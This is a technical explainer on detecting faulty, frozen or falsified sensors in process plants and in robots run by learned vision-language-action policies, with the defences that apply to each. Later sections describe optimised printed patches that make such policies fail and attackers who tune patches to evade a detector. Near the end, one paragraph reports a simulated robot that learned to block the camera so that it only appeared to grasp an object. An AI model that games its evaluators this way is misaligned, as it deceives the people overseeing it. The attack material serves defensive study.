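For a tank 4 metres tall, the measurement band extends from 5 centimetres below empty to 12.5 centimetres above full, which leaves room for small calibration errors. The gaps between the bands make a small error in the current less likely to turn a measurement into a failure signal. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the newer edition adds a safety margin for the control systems that read the signal and covers how a device behaves during start-up.

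A failure current does not show what kind of fault occurred. Digital connections can send a status with every reading, and another NAMUR recommendation, NE 107, sorts these statuses into four categories. The 2017 edition also ranks them by priority, according to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*. The table gives each category's definition from the OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth Interface*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, and the quality that the OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107* assigns to the reading.

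| Category | Meaning | Quality of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or something attached to it has malfunctioned | Bad |
| Function check | Someone is testing or reconfiguring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Bad |
| Out of specification | The device is working outside its specified range, or its self-checks show a deviation | Uncertain |
| Maintenance required | The reading is valid, but wear or deposits will soon restrict the device | Good |

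According to PROFIBUS, the organisation behind a communication system for factories and plants, the manufacturer first assigns each internal message to a category, and the user can change the assignment. The same deposit on a probe may therefore count as a maintenance request in one plant and a failure in another.

The status is useful only if something acts on it. A plant's control system can take a PID loop out of automatic operation when its reading is flagged as bad. A policy trained on readings alone has no input for the status, so the surrounding software has to intervene. An instrument can miss faults outside its own electronics. When sludge plugs the pressure tap in front of a level transmitter, the transmitter itself may still work properly and keep sending the status "good".

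### Rules for a single signal

The US ocean-observing programme's manual (U.S. IOOS, 2020) gives detailed rules for checking temperature and salinity sensors. Most of them would also work on a tank, although they are not a plant standard. A range check fails any value that the sensor can't produce and marks a value as suspect if it lies outside narrower limits chosen by the operator. A spike check compares each reading with the average of the readings just before and after it. In the manual's example, a difference of more than 3°C is suspect and more than 8°C is a failure.

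A rate-of-change check measures the step from one reading to the next. One example in the manual marks a step as suspect if it exceeds three standard deviations of the previous 25 hours' readings. U.S. IOOS warns that a failed check doesn't show which of the two readings is wrong. If a stuck level gauge comes free, for example, the reading that jumps is the first correct one, and a program that rejects it and keeps the previous value would continue to use the wrong level.

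A frozen signal passes all of these checks, so detecting it requires a flat-line check. The manual's example treats three equal readings in a row as suspect and five as a failure. This works because noise makes a healthy sensor's readings vary. If the tank's transmitter has noise of 10 millimetres and the level is steady, the chance that a reading lies within 1 millimetre of each of the four before it is about 1 in 55,000. At one reading a minute, the check would raise a false alarm roughly every 38 days.

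When a tap is plugged, the transmitter's electronics still add a little noise, so the readings may never be exactly equal. For a sensor wrapped in debris, U.S. IOOS suggests a separate check that flags readings that vary too little over a longer period, 12 hours in its example. A plant would need a much shorter period, because the PI controller in the tank example could cause an overflow in about an hour.

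In a tank that nobody is filling or emptying, a constant level reading is normal, especially if the display rounds to the nearest centimetre. A check for stuck readings therefore works better if it also uses valve positions or flows. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a guide for programmers of industrial control computers, recommends alerts for unexpected inactivity and cross-checks between different measurements. Even a slow check of this kind could have raised the alarm in time at Buncefield. Some instruments have such checks built in. A process-analyser specialist writing in Control Global's *Data validation* recalls that makers of gas chromatographs, which measure the composition of a stream, added limits on both the largest and the smallest plausible change.

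Similar rules work for cameras. Two images of a motionless scene differ slightly because of pixel noise, so an exact repeat usually means the software has delivered the same image twice. A single repeat may only mean that the policy reads images faster than the camera takes them. At 20 images a second, a check that waits for five repeats would still detect a freeze within about a quarter of a second. This check would miss a constant delay, in which every image is new but late. A timestamp reveals the delay if it is added by the camera when it takes the picture, rather than by the computer when the picture arrives.

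### Two-out-of-three voting

When two level transmitters disagree, the control system can tell that one of them is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the middle value, or accept a result on which at least two agree. If each sensor fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, or 34 times lower than for one sensor. The formula slightly overestimates the risk for a system that uses the middle value, because that value is still correct when one sensor reads too high and another too low.

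The assumption of independence matters far more. Suppose that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from events that disable all three at once. Then

P ≈ 3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

With β = 5%, independent failures contribute about 0.00027 and common-cause failures 0.0005, for a total of 0.00077. Voting is now only 13 times better than a single sensor. Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. A majority vote among five would almost eliminate the independent part, but the total would still be 0.00051.

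For three cameras above a milling machine, 5% is probably too low. If oil mist causes half of all camera failures and always clouds all three lenses at once, the vote has a 0.0051 probability of failing, about half that of a single camera.

If all three cameras are too clouded to show the parts in a bin, the control system may calculate the result "bin empty" from each image, and a vote would confirm the error. Because the cameras see the bin from different angles, the system can't compare their images pixel by pixel. It has to compare results calculated from the images, such as the position of a part, and an error in the software that calculates them would affect all three.

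U.S. IOOS describes the ideal second sensor as one that uses a different technology and has its own maintenance schedule, but notes that cost often rules this out. The different technology and the separate schedule both reduce β, the fraction of failures that share a common cause. If mist blinded every camera, for example, a scale under the bin could still show that parts were left, although it could not locate them. NAMUR's *NE 146 has been revised* lists an approach to determining common-cause failures among the additions to the 2021 edition of the guidance, which covers process analysers in safety systems.

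### Residuals and thresholds

A model of the plant can replace a second sensor, in which case the residual r is the reading minus the model's prediction. A healthy sensor also produces residuals because the reading and the prediction both contain errors, so the control system raises an alarm only when r exceeds a threshold.

With the Kalman filter from the tank example, the residual of a healthy sensor has a standard deviation σ of about 13 millimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3σ, or 39 millimetres, gives a false alarm once in 370 readings, or about four times a day at one reading a minute. A threshold of 5σ would reduce this to about once every three years, but only larger faults would set off the alarm.

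Even the 3σ threshold misses the frozen reading in that example, where the residual settled at 26 millimetres. A 2σ threshold would also narrowly miss it, and would raise a false alarm about every 22 minutes.

A single residual of 26 millimetres is unremarkable, but ten in a row, all in the same direction, are not. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such deviations:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k)/σ − κ)

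The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit H. The allowance κ makes the sum shrink back towards zero while the sensor is healthy. A second sum with the sign of r reversed detects readings that are too low. The table compares this test with a 3σ threshold, using the common settings κ = 0.5 and H = 5 and assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Constant error in the residual | Average readings until alarm, 3σ threshold | Average readings until alarm, CUSUM |
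|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM test detects small errors several times faster than the simple threshold, but the threshold is slightly faster for large ones, so it makes sense to run both. In the example with the frozen level reading, the CUSUM test raises an alarm after six minutes, when the true level has risen 6 centimetres.

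With H at 5, there is also a false alarm about every eight hours. If the transmitter sticks once a month, operators get more than 90 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop taking alarms seriously. Doubling H to 10 delays the alarm for the frozen reading by only three minutes and reduces false alarms to about one every seven weeks. A plant with 500 such loops would still get about ten false alarms a day.

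Slow drift is harder to detect because the filter follows it. If the transmitter's error grows by 1 millimetre a minute, the reading is 12 centimetres off after two hours, but the residual settles at 2.6 millimetres, or 0.2σ, which is less than the allowance κ. The reading has to be compared with a value that the suspect sensor does not influence, such as the reading of a second transmitter. The difference between the two readings keeps growing, and the CUSUM can detect the drift long before it stands out from the noise in a single comparison.

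### Separating sensor faults from motor faults

When a robot arm does not move as expected, the cause may be a wrong joint reading or a faulty motor. Sacchi, Incremona and Ferrara (2023), in *Sliding mode based fault diagnosis with deep reinforcement learning add-ons*, combined a learned detector with a classical one to distinguish the two. They tested it on a simulated Franka Panda arm with seven joints. A camera outside the robot measures the position of its hand. If that position differs from the one calculated from the joint readings, at least one joint encoder is wrong, whether or not a motor is also faulty.

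Sacchi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network that estimates each encoder's error from the hand's three coordinates and the seven joint readings. During training, the simulator added a random constant error of up to 0.35 radians (20 degrees) to the joint readings, and the penalty was the distance between the estimated and true errors. In operation, an estimate beyond 0.026 radians (1.5 degrees) in either direction raises an alarm for that joint, and the control system subtracts the estimate from the reading. Since the simulator supplies the true errors, ordinary regression could probably have trained the same network.

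The corrected readings then go to seven sliding-mode observers, one for each joint. An observer simulates the joint alongside the real one:

real joint: q″ = y + Δy

simulated joint: q̂″ = y + u

Here y is the commanded acceleration, Δy is the extra acceleration due to a motor fault, and u is a correction. The observer increases or decreases u at a fixed rate, depending on the gap between the simulated and measured motions, until the gap closes. u must then equal Δy, which reveals the motor fault. The encoder errors must be removed first, because otherwise the observer would compare its simulation with an incorrect measurement of the motion.

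The joint readings in the test runs included noise of up to 0.1 degrees. For sinusoidal motor faults with amplitudes of 3 to 8 radians per second squared, the scheme's estimation errors were typically about 0.2. The scheme distinguished an encoder fault from a motor fault on the same joint, and it raised no false alarm in a run where the joints under test had no faults.

For encoder faults on several joints, the typical estimation errors were between 0.009 and 0.040 radians. These estimates are accurate enough for joint 4, whose reading was off by 0.202 radians. On joint 2, the fault was 0.031 radians and the typical estimation error was 0.021, so the correction may remove only a small part of the fault. An error of 0.04 radians moves a point half a metre from the joint by 2 centimetres, which is too much for loading a milling machine.

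Three coordinates generally can't determine seven encoder errors, because an arm with seven joints can reach the same point in many postures. The network therefore relies on what was typical in training, so its estimates may be worse for unfamiliar faults. Sacchi and colleagues trained and tested it on constant encoder errors, whereas a frozen encoder's error changes whenever the joint moves. The scheme also assumes that the outside camera never fails. If oil mist shifts the hand's apparent position, the network may wrongly adjust readings from working encoders.

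### Comparing the images with the robot's motion

The reverse check uses the joint readings to test the cameras. When the arm moves, its image should move too, and the joint angles show how. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a monitor on this principle that works with an existing VLA without retraining it:

1. From the joint readings and recent commands, the monitor calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and where it should move next.
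2. It estimates the gripper's position and motion from the images and compares them with the calculation. It also checks the timestamps and searches recent images for signs of a lag or a repeat.
3. It combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 1, partly averaged over time, and uses the pattern of disagreement to classify the disturbance.
4. If recovery seems possible, it constructs a corrected image, lets the VLA plan from it and checks the plan before the robot moves. If the image stays frozen, it stops the robot.

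Yu and colleagues tested the monitor with the VLA π0 on simulated LIBERO tasks, running 2,000 episodes per condition. They compared the monitor with a simpler rule that pauses the robot while images are old or repeated. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Disturbance | π0 alone | Timestamp rule | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
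| Semi-transparent pattern in both images | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Drifting commands | 83.1% | 84.9% | 90.1% |

The timestamp rule correctly detected the delay but kept the robot waiting for a fresh image that never came. π0 alone could have completed three quarters of those tasks. A detector that only distinguishes between good and bad images can therefore do more harm than the fault. ActFovea's success rate without a disturbance suggests that its false alarms, if any, rarely spoiled a task.

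When both cameras froze, π0 on its own completed 3% of the tasks and failed the rest without stopping. ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 episodes. The robot made an average of two small movements after detection, compared with 259 when the stopping function was switched off. These counts leave out any movement between the freeze and its detection.

Yu and colleagues scored the timestamp rule as failing in every frozen episode because it never formally ended the task, although it issued a hold-still command at 97% of its decision points. The robot's physical behavior under the two methods therefore differed less than the scores of 100% and 0% suggest.

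The large gain with the semi-transparent pattern depends on how the researchers created it. ActFovea estimates the pattern Q and its opacity α by comparing the first disturbed image P with an earlier clean one, and then calculates

X = (P − α·Q) / (1 − α)

to recover the hidden picture X. At an opacity of 90%, the division by 0.1 also makes the image noise ten times stronger. For opaque tape, α is 1 and there is nothing left to recover. The method also needs clean images from the start of the task, which a lens that has been dirty since the morning can't provide. An incomplete version of the monitor can be worse than none. Without the part that constructs corrected images, success with the pattern fell to 16%.

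Comparing images with motion can expose a frozen image or an old recording that someone replays on purpose, but only while something is moving. When a robot arm is at rest above a bin, a frozen image and a live one look the same. The robot could make a small test movement before it relies on the image. Sacchi and colleagues mention a class of such active methods, which feed a test signal into a machine to make faults easier to detect.

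### A policy's confidence as an alarm

An alarm for faulty sensors could use the policy's own uncertainty. Some policies assign a probability to each possible action. For others, an engineer can have the policy plan the same movement several times and measure how much the plans differ. The alarm would go off when the probabilities are spread across many actions or the plans differ widely.

A memoryless policy without proprioception can't use its own confidence to detect a frozen camera image. Any confidence measure it calculates depends only on its current input, and the frozen image is identical to one that was correct when the camera took it, so the confidence is identical too. If the policy's confidence in its movement was high when the camera froze, it stays high while the arm pushes past the part.

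If a policy also receives joint readings, these gradually stop matching the image after a camera freezes. The mismatch may make the policy's plans vary more, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will. This signal would probably also come late, since the policies in Suh and colleagues' experiments moved almost normally for the first second after the wrist camera froze. The experiments did not measure confidence, so they are only indirect evidence of such a delay.

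A policy's confidence may well drop when the camera image is black or smeared, because such images are unlike those it was trained on. How reliably it drops depends on the policy, so engineers would have to measure this for each one. Blackout training probably weakens the signal, since it teaches the policy to produce a normal movement from a black image. Engineers who use blackout training therefore have even more reason to add a separate check that reports a lost camera.

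## Deliberate obstruction and false signals

The checks described so far look for accidental faults. People also deliberately disable sensors or make them give false readings, and their goals affect which sensors they choose and how long the interference lasts.

A worker may bypass the switch on a guard door to keep production going, and colleagues often know about the bypass. A saboteur on site wants damage or a stoppage and can reach lenses, cables and instruments by hand. A remote intruder changes readings on the network after the instrument has measured them, so a technician who checks the instrument afterwards will find nothing wrong with it. A remote intruder may alter many readings at once but can't cover a lens or change a signal that never passes through the network.

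Large surveys have covered only the worker's behaviour. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots that use large trained models and 61 of defences, nearly all from research. The attacks mainly target perception and the interface that turns a model's output into movement. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen.

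### Why workers defeat guards

An interlock is a device, such as a switch on a cell door, that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. A worker "defeats" a guard or interlock by putting it out of action. In 2004, researchers from the German accident insurers asked 940 people, most of them inspectors or safety specialists, how common this was. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were defeated, temporarily or permanently (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. Respondents thought that workers often defeated guards fitted with door switches but seldom defeated light curtains and laser scanners.

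Saving time (22%), pressure to work fast (14%) and higher output (7%) made up 43% of the reasons given.

Inspectors also recorded details of 202 machines on which they had found a defeated device. Most were not old, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. Defeating the device had taken 12 minutes on average. Where workers had defeated it to run the machine automatically or set it up, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the device working. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown how to defeat the device.

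In 69% of cases where workers had defeated a device for a particular task, they left it that way during automatic operation. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has worked at such a machine for months without an accident comes to regard it as harmless. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, although the defeated device did not necessarily cause all of them.

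The insurers' federation, DGUV, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with a shorter questionnaire. The 839 participants in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and the rest only for certain tasks. In woodworking and metalworking, the estimate was 39.6%.

Apfeld and colleagues asked about devices, mainly in metalworking, so their 37% is not directly comparable with the later 27%, which is a share of machines, although a DGUV press release described the 37% as a share of machines too. A machine counts if any of its devices is defeated, so the share of machines is normally higher than the share of devices. The 39.6% for wood and metal is therefore compatible with a fall since 2004, and 57% of the later participants believed that defeating had become less common over ten years. Both surveys collected estimates,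 and neither included inspections of a random sample of machines.

In the later survey, 63% of participants named troubleshooting among the most common occasions for defeating guards, 52% named setting up and 51% named repair. A dirty or frozen sensor is a typical reason for troubleshooting, so somebody is likely to open the guard and bypass its switch when the controller is least reliable.

In companies where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards at least sometimes, participants estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. The share reporting an accident due to a defeated safeguard was 37% in the tolerant companies and 18% elsewhere. This is a correlation, and tolerant companies may differ in other ways, such as size. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), defeated protective devices are thought to cause about 10,000 occupational injuries a year in Germany.

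Bypassing a door switch removes the device that would stop the arm if a learned controller went wrong, but usually doesn't affect the controller's readings. If robot cells resemble the other machines in the DGUV survey, about one in ten has a permanently disabled safeguard, which could not stop the arm if a frozen image sent it past its target.

### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards, and its third edition is *Safety of machinery* (2024). ISO's final draft defines defeat as bypassing an interlock or making it inoperative in a reasonably foreseeable way, by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape and wire. Removing the switch with an ordinary screwdriver also counts, so designers have to expect it.

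One countermeasure is to make interlocks harder to bypass. Many have a separate part on the door, the actuator, which operates the switch when the door closes. A coded actuator fits only certain switches. The lowest level of coding has at most nine variants, so a worker may well find a spare that fits, while the highest level has more than 1,000.

Coding does not remove the reasons people have for bypassing a protective device. The standard therefore has a chapter called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", which starts with the design of the whole system and treats obstacles to defeat as additional measures. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) supports this order, arguing that many machines lack a safe way to set up, adjust or troubleshoot them, so users defeat the guard to get the job done. DGUV publishes a matrix that designers can use to rate the incentive to bypass a protective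 device in advance.

Suppose oil mist clouds the camera above a bin several times per shift. Opening the cell door to wipe the lens cuts power to the arm, and restarting the cell takes ten minutes. Staff who bypass the door switch save those ten minutes at each cleaning. A door switch with stronger coding is harder to bypass, but the delay remains. A camera that staff can clean from outside the fence removes the reason to go in. If somebody has to watch the arm from close up, the designer can provide a slow mode that works only while the person holds down a switch.

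False alarms also give workers a reason to disable safeguards, for example when a camera check stops production unnecessarily twice an hour. Among the DGUV participants, 72% favoured intelligent safeguards, including cameras that distinguish people from machinery. Such a camera may interrupt work less often than a door switch, but dirt and deliberate obstruction can affect it too.

### How intent changes the probabilities

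Voting among three sensors works because two of them rarely fail together by chance. It doesn't protect against a saboteur who opens a cabinet that holds all three transmitters. Protection against sabotage depends on how many sensors one person can reach. Three transmitters of the same type in three locked rooms may therefore be safer than three different types in one cabinet, although the different types would be better against dirt.

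A saboteur can also choose when sensors fail, which raises the risk. Suppose a tank's level gauge is stuck 1% of the time, and its separate high-level switch is out of order 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, they coincide 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and most of those minutes are harmless because nobody is filling the tank. A saboteur can disable both devices just before a delivery.

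Someone who sends false readings can also choose values that look normal, such as a drift slow enough for the Kalman filter to follow. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors for industrial plants and found that three failed to detect several kinds of simple false signal.

Engineers can rarely estimate the probability of sabotage. Two lines of research need no such estimate because they assume a limit on what an adversary can change and calculate the worst result within that limit.

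### The worst case for a given sensor error

Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process in 2020. It adds an adversary to the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, commands and penalties used in reinforcement learning. The policy receives a false state x̃ instead of the true state x. The adversary can choose any x̃ from a set B(x), such as all levels within 5 centimetres of the true level.

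The command depends on the false state, while the plant responds from the true one. If neither the plant nor the policy is random, this means

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x̃(k))), with x̃(k) in B(x(k))

The worst total penalty from step k onwards is then

J(k, x) = max over x̃ in B(x) of [c(x, π(x̃)) + J(k+1, f(x, π(x̃)))]

where c is the penalty for a single step. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Because J(k+1) already contains the worst choices for all later steps, the formula covers an adversary who accepts a small effect now in order to cause a larger one later.

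The tank with a PI controller shows how worst-case errors differ from random ones. The controller has gains of 0.5 and 0.05 and receives a reading every minute. If each reading is 5 centimetres too high or too low at random, the errors partly cancel, and the true level typically strays about 3 centimetres from the setpoint. A constant error of 5 centimetres shifts the level by 5 centimetres. The worst sequence of errors of this size, which changes sign at the right moment, shifts it by a little over 6. This controller therefore copes well with small false signals, whatever their timing. But if B(x) contains every reading from empty to full, the worst case is an overflow.

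Huan Zhang and colleagues proved that the performance a learned policy can lose is limited by how much its choice of command can change when the true state x is replaced by another from B(x), the set of possible false states. They therefore added a penalty for such changes during training. However, a policy must still change its commands when the real state changes. If it gave the same command for every image, false images would not affect it, but it could not do its task.

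They also proved that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, although an ordinary finite decision process with discounted penalties always has one. Suppose a part lies in the left or right half of a bin, and the adversary can make each case look like the other. A policy that follows the camera always reaches into the wrong half. A policy that always reaches to the same side is best when the part is there but fails when it isn't. Choosing a side at random succeeds half the time in either case.

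The result also depends heavily on the choice of B(x). For camera images, researchers often allow a tiny change to every pixel, but a piece of tape on the lens or a printed pattern on the table changes a few pixels completely. A policy trained against one kind of change may have no protection against the other.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

The second approach puts no limit on the size of the error and instead limits the number of false sensors. Suppose a plant has p sensors, and sensor i reports

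y_i(k) = C_i·x(k) + e_i(k)

where the error e_i is zero for an honest sensor. Up to q sensors may report anything at all, and nobody knows which ones they are. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed in 2014 when a computer can still work out the true state of a linear plant from a series of readings. In terms of observability, the condition is that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after the removal of any 2q sensors.

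The number is 2q because no one knows in advance which sensors are false. Suppose q is 2 and the plant is no longer observable when four particular sensors are removed. Then two different states, x and x′, produce the same readings on all the other sensors. If the true state is x, an intruder can make two of the four report what they would for x′. If the true state is x′, an intruder can make the other two report what they would for x. Both situations produce identical readings, so no algorithm can distinguish them.

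If the condition holds, the computer can find the true state by searching for a state that agrees with at least p − q sensors. The true state does, because at least that many sensors are uncorrupted. Any candidate that agrees with p − q sensors must share at least p − 2q of them with the true state. Those sensors are enough to determine the state, so the candidate must be the true state.

A tank with three level transmitters can tolerate one false transmitter, because the plant stays observable after any two are removed. If two transmitters show 2.0 metres and the third shows 2.6, the level is 2.0 metres. With four transmitters, the plant can still tolerate only one false one. With five, it can tolerate two, because one transmitter remains after any four are removed. In this simple case, the result is the same as a majority vote.

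The result is more informative when the sensors measure different things. Suppose an upper tank pours into a lower one at a rate that depends on the upper level. A sensor on the lower tank can then determine both levels over time, but, as in the earlier example, one on the upper tank can't replace it. The number of false sensors that the plant can tolerate then depends on where the sensors are:

| Total sensors | On the upper tank | On the lower tank | False sensors tolerated |
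|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, an intruder who controls one of the two lower sensors creates a disagreement that the three upper sensors can't settle.

Detecting that some sensors are false takes fewer sensors than recovering the true state despite them. A monitoring system can detect up to q false sensors if the plant stays observable when any q sensors are removed. Two transmitters on a tank are therefore enough to detect that one of them is false.

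The theorem is harder to apply in real plants. Sensor noise keeps even genuine readings from agreeing exactly, so an intruder can hide a small error within the tolerance. The number of possible sets of false sensors also grows quickly, from 10 with five sensors and two false ones to about 17 trillion with 100 sensors and 10 false ones, although faster search methods exist for some plants. The theorem also assumes a linear model, which no one has for the camera images of a large VLA.

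### Printed patterns in front of a VLA

A person can mislead a camera without covering it. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested printed patches that occupy only part of the image. They compared a randomly patterned patch with one optimised by computer to disrupt the policy. The table shows the share of failed episodes, averaged over four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
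|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |
| OpenVLA with Yin and Zhang's defence | 23.3% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

The random patch is roughly like an accidental obstruction, such as a label stuck in the wrong place. It raised π0's failure rate by less than 5 percentage points, while the optimised patch raised it by 48. An engineer who tested π0 only with random obstructions would therefore learn little about how it responds to deliberate ones. OpenVLA failed every task when the optimised patch covered about 5% of the image, so a check for dark or mostly blocked images might not detect the patch.

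The defence retrains only the part of the policy that processes images. An unchanged copy of the policy receives clean images, while the copy in training receives the same images with a patch added. Training pushes the second copy to attend to the same parts of the scene as the first. The defence does not slow the policy in operation. Yin and Zhang optimised new patches against the retrained policy, with full access to its image encoder, and even then the failure rate rose by less than 3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which made the image features as a whole less sensitive to patches, failed in 96.6% of episodes under the same kind of attack.

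Yin and Zhang also ran 2,000 trials on a real tabletop arm, with five tasks and 500 trials per condition. Success fell from 71.6% without a patch to 23.0% with an optimised one. The earlier defence raised it to 40.6% and the new one to 67.4%. The real trials didn't include a random patch, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the optimised pattern rather than from having any patch in view. The retrained policy sometimes still failed when the arm completely hid the target.

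### Checking where the robot appears in the image

Retraining prepares a policy for patches like those used in training. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) instead check the image against the joint readings. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to distort how the policy's image encoder represents the robot. The patch either resembles a second robot or makes the real one harder to recognise. It doesn't affect the joint readings, so they no longer match the image.

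The check works in three steps:

1. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the calibrated position of the camera, a program calculates which parts of the image should show the robot.
2. It compares the encoder's features for each part of the image with typical features of the robot and of the background. Each part k receives a weight w(k), which is high if it resembles the robot, and the weights add up to 1.
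3. It calculates the discrepancy D = √(Σ w(k)·d(k)²), where d(k) is the distance from part k to the nearest place where the robot should be.

D is close to zero when everything that resembles the robot is where it should be according to the joint readings. If D exceeds a threshold, the program hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the encoder, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit. This method doesn't require retraining the policy.

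Wang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For OpenVLA and π0, the average over four groups of tasks was between 0.95 and 0.999, depending on the attack. When lighting and background changed, AUROC fell no lower than 0.905 in any group.

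Under attack, OpenVLA's success rate was 0% to 10% without the defence and 40% to 75% with it. Without an attack, the rate was 53% to 78%, and the defence changed it by at most 3 percentage points. On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The program detected the patch in all 20 defended trials.

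One of the simulated attacks added a second robot arm to the image, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%. Five detectors that used only the images did little better than guessing in most cases because the second arm looked natural, while the joint-based check reached average scores of 0.974 for OpenVLA and 0.950 for π0. In a factory, a neighbouring cell may well contain an identical arm. A policy trained without a second arm in view might make mistakes even when there is no attacker, and a detector set up without one might raise constant false alarms.

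Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. They optimised patches to keep D low in one test and to preserve the encoder's features of the robot in the other. In both tests, the better a patch met the added requirement, the less it disrupted the policy, until it had about as much effect as a patch of random noise. These tests used only OpenVLA and one group of tasks. Even a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate on that group from 14% to 36% in Yin and Zhang's experiments.

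The number of independent sensors limits the method. The camera and the joint encoders both give the position of the hand, so a disagreement between them shows that one is wrong. Blaming the camera means assuming that the encoders are correct. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker puts a printed pattern on a table, but not when a remote intruder can change joint readings on the network. The encoders also don't measure the position of the part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack which changes only how the policy perceives an object could go undetected. Detecting it would require a second sensor for the part, such as a scale or a camera on a separate network.

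### A misleading view that training produced

A camera can also give a false impression without anyone intending it. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object. Human evaluators compared short video clips of its attempts, and the robot was rewarded for the behavior they preferred. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators could not judge depth from that single view, and the researchers solved the problem by adding visual depth cues.

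## Fallback controllers and independent safety functions

After a plant detects a faulty sensor, its equipment still needs a command immediately. Engineers usually surround a learned controller with several protective layers. Fixed limits restrict the commands it can send, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler controller or an operator. Separate safety functions stop the arm or shut the valve regardless of what the other layers do. A layer helps against a sensor fault only if it doesn't rely on the faulty reading.

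### Limits and monitors

The simplest limit keeps the command within a fixed range:

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, π(o)))

A second limit often restricts how much u can change from one step to the next. Neither limit uses a sensor, so a false reading can't disable either one.

In the tank example, a level reading of zero made the PI controller raise the inflow by almost a cubic metre per minute. If the pipe can carry that much, the remaining 2 metres fill in just over two minutes. If limits keep the inflow at most 0.1 cubic metres per minute above the outflow, which is constant in this example, the tank takes at least 20 minutes to overflow. This gives the other layers almost ten times as long to act, though the limits don't prevent the overflow themselves. They also slow the controller's recovery when the level really is low.

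A speed limit reduces how far a robot arm travels before the software detects a sensor failure. If the software needs a quarter of a second to detect a frozen image, an arm moving at 1.1 metres per second travels about 27 centimetres in that time, while an arm limited to 0.25 metres per second travels about 6 centimetres.

A rule that the level must stay below 3.5 metres offers less protection, because it never takes effect if the transmitter has frozen at a lower reading.

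The monitor has to hand over control early enough for the fallback to bring the plant back to a safe state. If the level in a tank can rise by 10 centimetres a minute and an operator needs five minutes to respond and close the valve, the handover must happen while the level is at least 50 centimetres below the rim. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Without one, a loose connector that fails and recovers every few seconds could switch the plant back and forth between two controllers.

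The safety functions that back up the monitor need their own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process. They also need to be left working after each test, unlike the high-level switch at Buncefield, which was disabled.

### Handing over step by step

The quickest response to a lost reading is to hold the last command. In the tank, this works while inflow and outflow nearly match. If inflow exceeds outflow by 10 litres a minute, the level takes more than three hours to rise from 2 metres to the rim. Holding a position command stops a robot arm, but holding a speed command keeps it moving. In a reactor whose temperature can run away, holding the last command may be safe for only seconds or minutes.

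Holding the last reading is often worse because it affects a PI controller the same way a frozen transmitter does. Software that fills a gap with the previous value therefore has to pause the integral term or limit how long it keeps using that value.

A virtual sensor can keep the normal controller running for longer. If the tank in the earlier example can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres, three standard errors of the Kalman filter's estimate reach that limit about 43 minutes after the readings stop. A biased flowmeter would shorten this time, so the plant should switch to the next fallback well before then.

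Switching to a PID controller helps if the PID loop doesn't need the failed sensor. A learned controller may use a camera, an analyser and ten temperatures, while the PID loop needs only a level measurement. If the camera fails, the PID loop still works. But if the level transmitter fails, a PID controller that reads the same transmitter will make the same mistake, however simple and well tested it is.

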